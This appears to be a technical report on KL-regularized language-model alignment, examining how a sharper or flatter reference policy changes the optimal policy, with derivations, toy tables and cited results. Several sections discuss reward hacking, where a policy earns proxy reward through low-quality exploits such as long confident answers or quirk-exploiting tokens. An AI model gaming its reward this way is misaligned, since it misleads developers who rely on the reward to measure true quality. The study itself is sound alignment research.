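# How the Sharpness of the Reference Policy Affects KL-Regularized Alignment

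## The reference policy, the KL penalty and what sharpness means

KL-regularized alignment trains a language model to earn a high reward, while a KL penalty keeps its response probabilities close to those of a fixed model, the reference policy. The reference is usually the model as it was before this training. Researchers call a reference sharp or peaked if it puts most of its probability on a few responses, whereas a flatter reference spreads its probability over many. With the same reward and penalty, a sharp reference and a flat one can lead to quite different aligned models.

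### From a language model to a policy with a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on rewards, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. In alignment, the policy is the language model, and an action is normally an entire response.

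A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France may generate similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses, until it answers "Paris". The fine-tuned model is the most common choice of reference policy.

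The reward can come from a reward model, which is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single score. Developers fit it to human comparisons between pairs of responses. The standard version models the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. A verifiable reward replaces the learned score with a check. For example, when a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a response gets 1 if its extracted answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests.

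Either way, the score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure, and strong optimization of the proxy makes the two diverge. According to Lambert, when a policy is trained against a reward model, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while the true reward rises, peaks and then declines. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through responses whose true reward is low, such as long, confident answers that are unhelpful, or repeated rare tokens that exploit a quirk in the reward model. Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, but a test suite that misses a case still rewards code that fails on that case.

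### The objective

The KL-regularized objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible responses to the prompt x and weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability for that response. The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight against the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that implementations often estimate the penalty from log-probability differences at each token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

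If the reference gives a response a probability of 10%, a policy that always produces that response has a KL of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, so its penalty is 2.30β. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8β. A policy that never gives the 10% response but otherwise copies the reference has a penalty of only about 0.105β. The KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes adopting responses that are rare under the reference much more than dropping responses the reference gives.

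β has no absolute size. Multiply both the reward and β by ten and the best policy stays the same, which means that values of β from different papers are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

### Why the penalty exists

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early work on GPT-2, gave several reasons for the KL penalty. Human labelers judged the style of a continuation, such as whether it was positive or vividly descriptive, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also kept the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's scores were still valid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the reference policy encodes the model's fluency, its ability to follow instructions and a prior over reasonable responses, and that the penalty discourages the trained policy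 from moving away from them.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that even a perfect reward would not make the KL penalty unnecessary. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top. A model that writes the same poem every time is undesirable, even if that poem is the best one. This concentration on one or a few responses when many are equally good is called mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward itself, and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

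*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, so it cannot collapse completely. This guarantee is weak because those probabilities can still be tiny, such as one in a billion.

The penalty may also help a model keep its older skills. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forgetting of earlier tasks tracks the KL divergence between the initial and trained models, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping the trained model close to the initial one in general than for using this exact penalty.

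The KL penalty has a mixed record as a defence against reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model at KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the hacking rate on the countdown task stayed above 96% in every variant that combined supervised fine-tuning, a verifiable reward and the KL penalty. The paper's explanation, which seems worth taking seriously, is that a hacked response can reuse many of the reference's tokens and local patterns, so its KL stays low. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general objection that a policy kept close to the reference is still maximizing a flawed proxy.

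Partly for these reasons, and partly because long training runs on verifiable rewards benefit from freer exploration, many developers now omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without it. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and collaborators found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. The objective then no longer includes the reference policy, whose sharpness can matter only through the starting model.

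### Sharpness in a toy example

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and that the reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out it is:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.898$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Certainty has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split has the maximum, 1.099.

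We sharpen the reference policy by raising each probability to a power α above 1 and renormalizing. At α = 2, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have squares 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46. Dividing by this sum gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. An α between 0 and 1 flattens the policy. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but the odds between any two of them are raised to the power α. The odds of A against C start at 6 to 1, rise to 36 to 1 at α = 2, and fall to about 2.4 to 1 at α = 0.5.

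| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.473 | 0.600 | 0.783 |
| Probability of B | 0.334 | 0.300 | 0.196 |
| Probability of C | 0.193 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.038 | 0.898 | 0.594 |
| KL of a policy that always answers A | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| KL of a policy that always answers C | 1.65 | 2.30 | 3.83 |

The last two rows show the intuition for treating sharpness as a safeguard. Sharpening the reference raises the KL penalty for switching entirely to C by two-thirds. This discourages the switch if C is a hack, but it does so equally if C is a rare correct answer.

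An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows where sharpness enters the objective:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

The penalty amounts to a bonus for the policy's own entropy plus a bonus for responses that are probable under the reference. Sharpening the reference strengthens only the bonus for probable responses.

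### Three different temperatures

The word "temperature" causes a good deal of confusion here, because authors use it for three separate settings.

"Temperature" can refer to the temperature of the reference, which is 1/α, so a reference with α = 2 has a temperature of 0.5. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses the term in this sense, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) accordingly calls α an inverse temperature.

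The KL coefficient β is also called a temperature in work by Korbak and colleagues, in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) and in Liu's *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The name comes from the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), so β divides the reward as temperature divides energy in physics. Wang and colleagues attach their β to the reward instead of the penalty, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.

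Decoding temperature, the setting familiar to users of language models, divides the finished model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) by a number T during sampling. It works token by token, which Mittal and colleagues point out is different from raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power. Because it is applied after the reward has shaped the model, a low decoding temperature amplifies the influence of both the reference and the reward, whereas a larger α amplifies only the reference's influence and a smaller β only the reward's.

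These settings are easy to confuse in practice. In one of the first experiments of this kind, Ziegler and colleagues wanted better samples, so they divided the pretrained model's logits by T, with T = 0.7 for the style tasks. They did this before reinforcement learning and used the modified model as both the starting point and the reference, so they sharpened the reference policy, even though the change looks like a decoding choice.

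### Sharp and wrong

Entropy is an average over the whole distribution, so it doesn't show which response is correct. If we swap the probabilities of A and C in the toy reference, so that A has 0.1 and C has 0.6, the entropy is still 0.898. But if A is the correct answer, sharpening to α = 2 raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.783 in the original reference and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.022 in the swapped one.

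Coverage, the probability that the reference gives to good responses, distinguishes these cases. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of both post-training and Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A common related measurement is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled responses. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. At p = 0.1, at least one of ten samples succeeds 65% of the time. After sharpening has cut p to 0.022, this falls to about 20%.

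Real models show the same problem. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's single most likely output is often of poor quality. Mittal and colleagues trained models only to produce responses that were likely under the base model, and found that likely responses tend to be short. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained this way, reached 19.6% accuracy on the Math-500 problem set, but 60.0% when the likelihood calculation ignored the token that closes a response, which removed the advantage of stopping early. They also tried methods that sharpen at sampling time without any training. These methods beat ordinary sampling with two 3B models on easier mathematics, but did worse than it with Qwen3-4B on harder contest problems. A natural explanation is that sharpening raises accuracy where the model already favours correct answers and lowers it elsewhere.

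A reference policy can be too sharp even when its average action is reasonable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment outside language models that kept the reference's average action fixed, at a level that achieved 60% of optimal performance, and shrank only the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and returns collapsed or stalled.

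A sharper reference may plausibly protect against reward hacking, because it penalizes improbable responses more heavily and many exploits of a reward model are improbable under a fluent reference. The countdown result shows that some exploits are not improbable. It is unclear whether the protection holds often enough to be worth having, and how many good answers it suppresses.

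## The optimal policy under a sharpened or flattened reference

For any reward, reference and KL coefficient, the KL-regularized objective has a single optimal policy, given by a short formula. We can use this formula to calculate how much probability a sharper reference removes from an exploit and from a rare good answer.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Writing the KL penalty inside the expectation gives

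$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(y) - \beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big]$$

Taking −β outside the expectation combines the reward and the reference in one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y) - \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

The product in the inner brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

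$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term of J is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy π\* is the only maximizer of J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines. By the same identity, any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*.

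*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, sets the derivative to zero and solves for π. The entropy term makes the objective strictly concave, so the solution is unique.

The reference is a factor in the optimal policy, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes KL-regularized alignment as reweighting responses that the base model already supports. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and β is 0.5, this reweighting can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55.

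Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, aligning a model means choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and either step can go wrong. Sharpening the reference changes the target, so that setting α = 2, for example, counts the prior twice.

### Raising the reference to a power

The derivation works for any reference, including a tempered one. Replace π_ref with π_ref^α / C, where C is the sum of π_ref^α over all responses. C is the same for every response, so it disappears into the normalizing constant:

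$$\pi^*_{\alpha,\beta}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_{\alpha,\beta}}$$

Mittal and colleagues train models towards this distribution and call the method tilted sampling. The optimal policy's log-probability is a weighted sum of the reference's log-probability, with weight α, and the reward, with weight 1/β.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses: a common good answer, a rare good answer, a poor answer and a rare exploit. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.29 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 2. The two good answers have a true reward of 1, and the others have a true reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 7.39, 7.39, 1 and 54.6. At α = 1, multiplying these factors by the reference probabilities gives 4.43, 0.74, 0.29 and 0.55, which sum to 6.01, so the optimal policy gives the exploit a probability of 0.55/6.01,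 or about 9%.

| | Reference, before any reward | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 60% | 40.7% | 73.8% | 94.2% |
| Rare good answer | 10% | 16.6% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Poor answer | 29% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Rare exploit | 1% | 38.8% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Average true reward | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

With the flattened reference, alignment lowers the true reward from 0.70 to 0.57 while nearly doubling the proxy reward. The sharpened reference almost eliminates the exploit and gives the highest true reward, even though it gives the lowest proxy reward of the three aligned policies.

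The rare good answer loses probability as a result. At α = 2 it is less likely than the poor answer, even though the proxy reward correctly ranks the good answer higher. The order flips when α exceeds about 1.88, because the poor answer's higher probability under the reference then outweighs its lower reward.

Differentiating the log of the optimum shows which responses benefit from sharpening:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\log\pi^*_{\alpha,\beta}(y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^*_{\alpha,\beta}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\big]$$

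A response gains probability if its log-probability under the original reference is above the average for the aligned policy's responses, and loses probability if it is below. The true reward does not appear in this expression. The proxy reward affects the change only through this average, which is why flattening doesn't always help the rare good answer. Its share peaks at about 17% near α = 0.54, and flattening the reference further gives so much probability to the exploit that the rare good answer loses too.

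### The same objective in two other forms

Expanding the penalty against the tempered reference separates it into two terms, plus a constant that doesn't affect the optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}/C\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \beta H(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] - \beta\log C$$

The policy's entropy has weight β, and the log-likelihood of its responses under the reference has weight αβ. In the standard objective the two weights are equal.

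We can also split αβ into β and β(α−1). The β part rebuilds the ordinary KL penalty against the untempered reference, and the rest joins the reward:

$$r'(y) = r(y) + \beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

This is Corollary 1 of Wang and colleagues, rewritten in this report's notation. Sharpening the reference is equivalent to keeping the original and adding a bonus for likely responses, and flattening it is equivalent to adding a bonus for unlikely ones.

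In the four-response example, α = 2 lowers the exploit's reward from 2 to −0.30, the common good answer's from 1 to 0.74, and the rare good answer's from 1 to −0.15. The exploit already had the highest reward, and α = 0.5 raises it to 3.15 because flattening the reference adds more reward to rarer responses.

With the bonus form, nobody has to build a tempered model. Wang and colleagues draw n candidates from the ordinary reference, score each by r/β + (α−1) log π_ref, and pick one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. They show that the divergence from the intended distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When α is below 1, the result can still be far from that distribution if n is small. For example, ten draws from the reference include the 1% exploit less than 10% of the time, so the sampler cannot reproduce the 39% in the table with n = 10.

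### Cooling the finished policy

Raising the finished policy to a power c, which is the same as sampling whole responses from it at temperature 1/c, gives

$$\pi^*_{\alpha,\beta}(y)^{c} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{c\alpha}\,e^{c\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Cooling therefore multiplies α and 1/β by the same number, while sharpening the reference or lowering the KL coefficient changes only one of them. In the example, the three changes give quite different policies:

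| | Entropy weight | Log-likelihood weight | Common good | Rare good | Poor | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.8% | 12.3% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Sharpened reference: α = 2, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 94.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Cooled policy: α = 2, β = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 95.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Lower KL coefficient: α = 1, β = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 48.0% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 43.6% |

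The cooled policy is similar to the one with a sharpened reference, but it gives the exploit about seven times as much probability. Cooling also preserves the finished policy's ranking of responses, while sharpening the reference can change it, as it did for the rare good answer and the poor one.

As the reference becomes sharper without limit, the optimal policy concentrates on the reference's most likely response, whatever its reward. As the KL coefficient approaches zero, only the responses with the highest reward remain. Lowering the optimal policy's own temperature toward zero leaves the response with the highest value of r + αβ log π_ref, which balances reward against likelihood under the reference.

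Several papers give the entropy and log-likelihood terms separate weights. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, did so to restore diversity after alignment, and Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, did so mainly to make the aligned model more concentrated. Both modified Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward through the policy, and the unknown Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With a tempered reference, the same step gives

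$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \alpha\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The training loss therefore needs only two coefficients where standard DPO has one.

In their experiments, however, Slocum and colleagues and Omura and colleagues changed the entropy weight and kept the log-likelihood weight fixed. This changes α and 1/β together, which raises or lowers the temperature of the resulting policy. Slocum and colleagues derive this and call the setting a global temperature. Both groups' results are therefore informative about whole-response temperature but don't isolate the effect of the reference's sharpness.

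The two groups moved the temperature in opposite directions, and both reported gains. Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a Mistral-7B policy. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, it beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Omura and colleagues lowered the temperature of a similar model slightly, by a power of about 1.05, and its score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 28.8 to 30.7. Their gain on GSM8K was about the size of the variation between training runs. They also found that a higher temperature did better with more than 100 attempts per HumanEval problem. These results are consistent with a lower temperature being better for a single attempt and a higher one being better for many attempts at a hard problem.

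An ordinary entropy bonus, a common addition in reinforcement learning, has the same double effect. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that adding a bonus of weight η to an objective with KL coefficient β gives an optimum proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\Big)$$

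The bonus both flattens the reference and weakens the effect of the reward. With η = β = 0.5, the reference's exponent falls to 0.5 and the exploit gets 17% of the probability, compared with 39% when we flatten the reference alone.

### The optimum as an opinion pool

Statisticians combine several experts' probability distributions by raising each to a weight, multiplying them and renormalizing, which they call a logarithmic opinion pool. Wang and colleagues point out that the tempered optimum has this form. The experts are the reference and a distribution q(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), which expresses the reward model's preferences as probabilities:

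$$\pi^*_{\alpha,\beta}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y)^{1/\beta}$$

In a classical pool the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. In the example's standard setting they sum to three, with a weight of 1 for the reference and 2 for the reward. The ratio of the weights is the relative trust in the two experts, and their sum controls how concentrated the result is. Cooling the policy doubles both weights, to 2 and 4, and keeps the relative trust the same, while sharpening the reference doubles only the reference's weight, giving 2 and 2. Sharpening the reference therefore means trusting it more relative to the reward, which is sensible only if the reference's preferences deserve that trust.

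A pool can have more than two experts, and the reference can itself be a pool. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models repeatedly used the geometric mean of their neighbours' probabilities as the reference for their next update. Such a reference needn't be sharp even if its members are. For example, if two models put 90% on opposite answers, their geometric mean is 50–50 after normalization.

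### Zero, infinite and negative exponents

At α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary tilted policy. At α = 0, every response has equal weight under the reference, so the policy depends only on the reward. In the example, this raises the exploit's share to 78%.

For full-length responses, α = 0 would produce mostly gibberish even with a perfect reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If good responses score 1, the rest score 0 and β is 0.01, each good response gets about 10⁴³ times the weight of a bad one. Most of the probability would still go to gibberish unless at least one response in 10⁴³ were good. The reference makes the problem manageable by favoring coherent responses.

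The situation is different when there are only a few possible answers. Wang and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with two to five options and fitted α and β to a small set of questions with known answers. The best α was close to zero when the proxy reward was highly accurate, because the reward alone was enough to identify the answer, and larger when the proxy was moderately accurate.

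As α grows without limit at a fixed β, the policy approaches the reference's most likely response. If several responses tie for most likely, the reward determines how they share the probability. Otherwise the reward has no influence, which completely prevents rare exploits but also prevents alignment. For language models, the reference's most likely response is often short or poor.

A negative α favours responses for being unlikely under the reference. At α = −1, the exploit in the example gets 98% of the probability. Negative weights also occur in practice. Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models on GSM8K, with one of them generating the candidates. When Qwen2-1.5B was the generator, its own fitted weight was −2.36, and the weight of Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, was 35.0. The scores were per-token averages, so these weights are not exact exponents on whole responses.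 A plausible explanation for the negative weight is that the weaker model's errors overlapped with the stronger one's, so subtracting its scores removed some shared mistakes. Qwen2 had also generated every candidate, which kept the negative weight from selecting gibberish.

### Reversing the KL divergence

Everything so far uses KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses. Some methods use the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's responses. The part of that objective that depends on π is

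$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \beta\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Setting its derivative equal to a multiplier Λ, which enforces that the probabilities sum to one, gives r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_y r(y)$$

GX-Chen and colleagues prove this assuming the reference supports at least one response with the maximum reward. Λ has no closed form, but it is easy to find numerically.

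In the four-response example at β = 0.5, Λ is about 2.009 and the exploit gets 58% of the probability with the forward KL, compared with 9% with the reverse KL. The forward KL penalizes a policy for abandoning responses that the reference produces, but barely penalizes it for adopting one that the reference rarely produces.

Sharpening the reference hardly helps here. At α = 0.5, 1 and 2, the exploit gets 62%, 58% and 55% of the probability, and even with an infinitely sharp reference it still gets 50%. This fits another result from GX-Chen and colleagues, that the forward-KL optimum can give probability to responses that are impossible under the reference if they have a higher reward than anything the reference can produce. So whether a sharp reference protects against rare exploits depends on the direction of the KL penalty.

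That dependence matters because developers may not know which penalty they are using. Training estimates the KL from samples, and a common implementation differentiates through the estimate as if it were a loss. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this doesn't produce the intended gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that researchers had not systematically studied how the choice of estimator affects the resulting models. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

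### How close training gets to the optimum

The formulas give the optimum over all possible distributions. A neural network may be unable to represent it, and training may end well before reaching it.

Some training runs leave the policy close to its starting point, whatever the optimal policy looks like. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train looped language models, which apply the same layers several times. In a successful run, the KL from the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In four runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it was still around 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. So if a developer sharpens the reference in the penalty but starts from the original model, the policy may show little of the sharpening after a short run.

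Stopping early can also be an advantage when the optimum of the objective is bad. Mittal and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model only to produce likely responses. It reached 63.5% on Math-500 at its best early checkpoint, then collapsed to 19.6% with further training.

Two procedures with the same optimum can still produce different results. Suppose a developer trains a policy, resets the reference to that policy and trains again. After k rounds the exponents on the reward add up, and the optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β), the same as training once with β/k. The later references may be much sharper than the first, but they have been tilted by the reward and are not powers of the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared the two procedures and found that the proxy rewards matched. However, the true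 reward was significantly higher with resets, which the formula does not account for.

As β approaches zero from above, the optimal policy keeps only the highest-reward responses, in the proportions that the tempered reference gives them. When β is exactly zero, there is no penalty and every mixture of those responses is equally good, so the result depends on the path training takes. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training then collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

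There is a way to check whether a trained policy has arrived. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z$$

The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example at α = 1, the left-hand side is 0.897 for all four responses, including the exploit. If the left-hand values differ between responses, the policy is not at the optimum, and the responses with above-average values have too little probability. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training loss from the condition that these values are equal and shows that samples from a different policy are enough to test it. For a tempered reference, π_ref^α replaces π_ref.

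## Tempering whole responses and tempering single tokens

The formula for the optimum raises the reference's probability of each whole response to the power α. However, a language model generates one token at a time, and the normalizing sum over all possible responses has too many terms to compute. Lowering the decoding temperature is easy but gives a different distribution. Several algorithms approximate π_ref^α, and the slowest take dozens of times as long as ordinary decoding.

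### A sum of powers and a power of sums

At a decoding temperature of 1/α, the decoder raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalizes before drawing the token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove in their Proposition 1 that this does not sample from the power distribution. Given the tokens so far, the two methods give a next token $y_t$ these relative weights:

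$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t},\,y_{>t})^{\alpha} \qquad\quad \text{token-level cooling: } \Big(\sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t},\,y_{>t})\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Both sums run over every way the response could continue. If α is above 1, splitting the same total probability among more continuations lowers the sum of powers but leaves the power of the sum unchanged. The power distribution therefore gives more weight to a token that leads to one likely continuation than to an equally probable token that leads to many unlikely ones, while token-level cooling gives both tokens the same weight.

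Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token responses made from the tokens a and b. Their printed probabilities sum to 0.90, so the table shows each one divided by 0.90, which doesn't change the comparison. The response aa has probability zero.

| | Original model | Token-level cooling, T = 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44.4% | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| ba | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |
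| bb | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |

The most likely response is ab, but the most likely first token is b, at 55.6%. Token-level cooling raises the probability that the first token is b, so ab becomes less likely than it was in the original model.

The exact relation between the two distributions is simple. Let $Z_t$ be the number by which the decoder divides when it renormalizes at step t:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{cooled}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

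$Z_t$ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one next token, and it shrinks as the probability spreads out. In the example, it is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, so cooling doubles the weight of ba and bb relative to ab. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for responses of two tokens.

This distinction matters for interpreting experiments such as that of Ziegler and colleagues, who divided the pretrained model's logits by 0.7 and so tempered the reference one token at a time. Compared with raising π_ref to the power 1/0.7 over whole responses, this gives relatively more probability to responses along which the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

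Karan and Du argue that the power distribution's weighting of tokens is useful for reasoning, because some tokens look good on average but lead only to unlikely continuations. Their argument assumes that likely solutions tend to be correct. This assumption held well enough on several benchmarks for power sampling at α = 4 to come close to the performance of reinforcement learning.

### Revising a draft

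Metropolis-Hastings is a standard algorithm for sampling from a distribution that we know only up to its normalizing constant. Karan and Du apply it to the power distribution as follows:

1. Generate a draft y.
2. Pick a position in the draft at random and regenerate everything from there on, which gives a candidate y′.
3. Replace the draft with the candidate with probability A, and otherwise keep the draft.
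4. Repeat.

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the draft is y. The q terms correct for the proposal model producing some responses more often than others, and the normalizing constant cancels. Since a move can restart from the first token, the chain can reach any response from any other, and with enough moves its drafts follow the power distribution.

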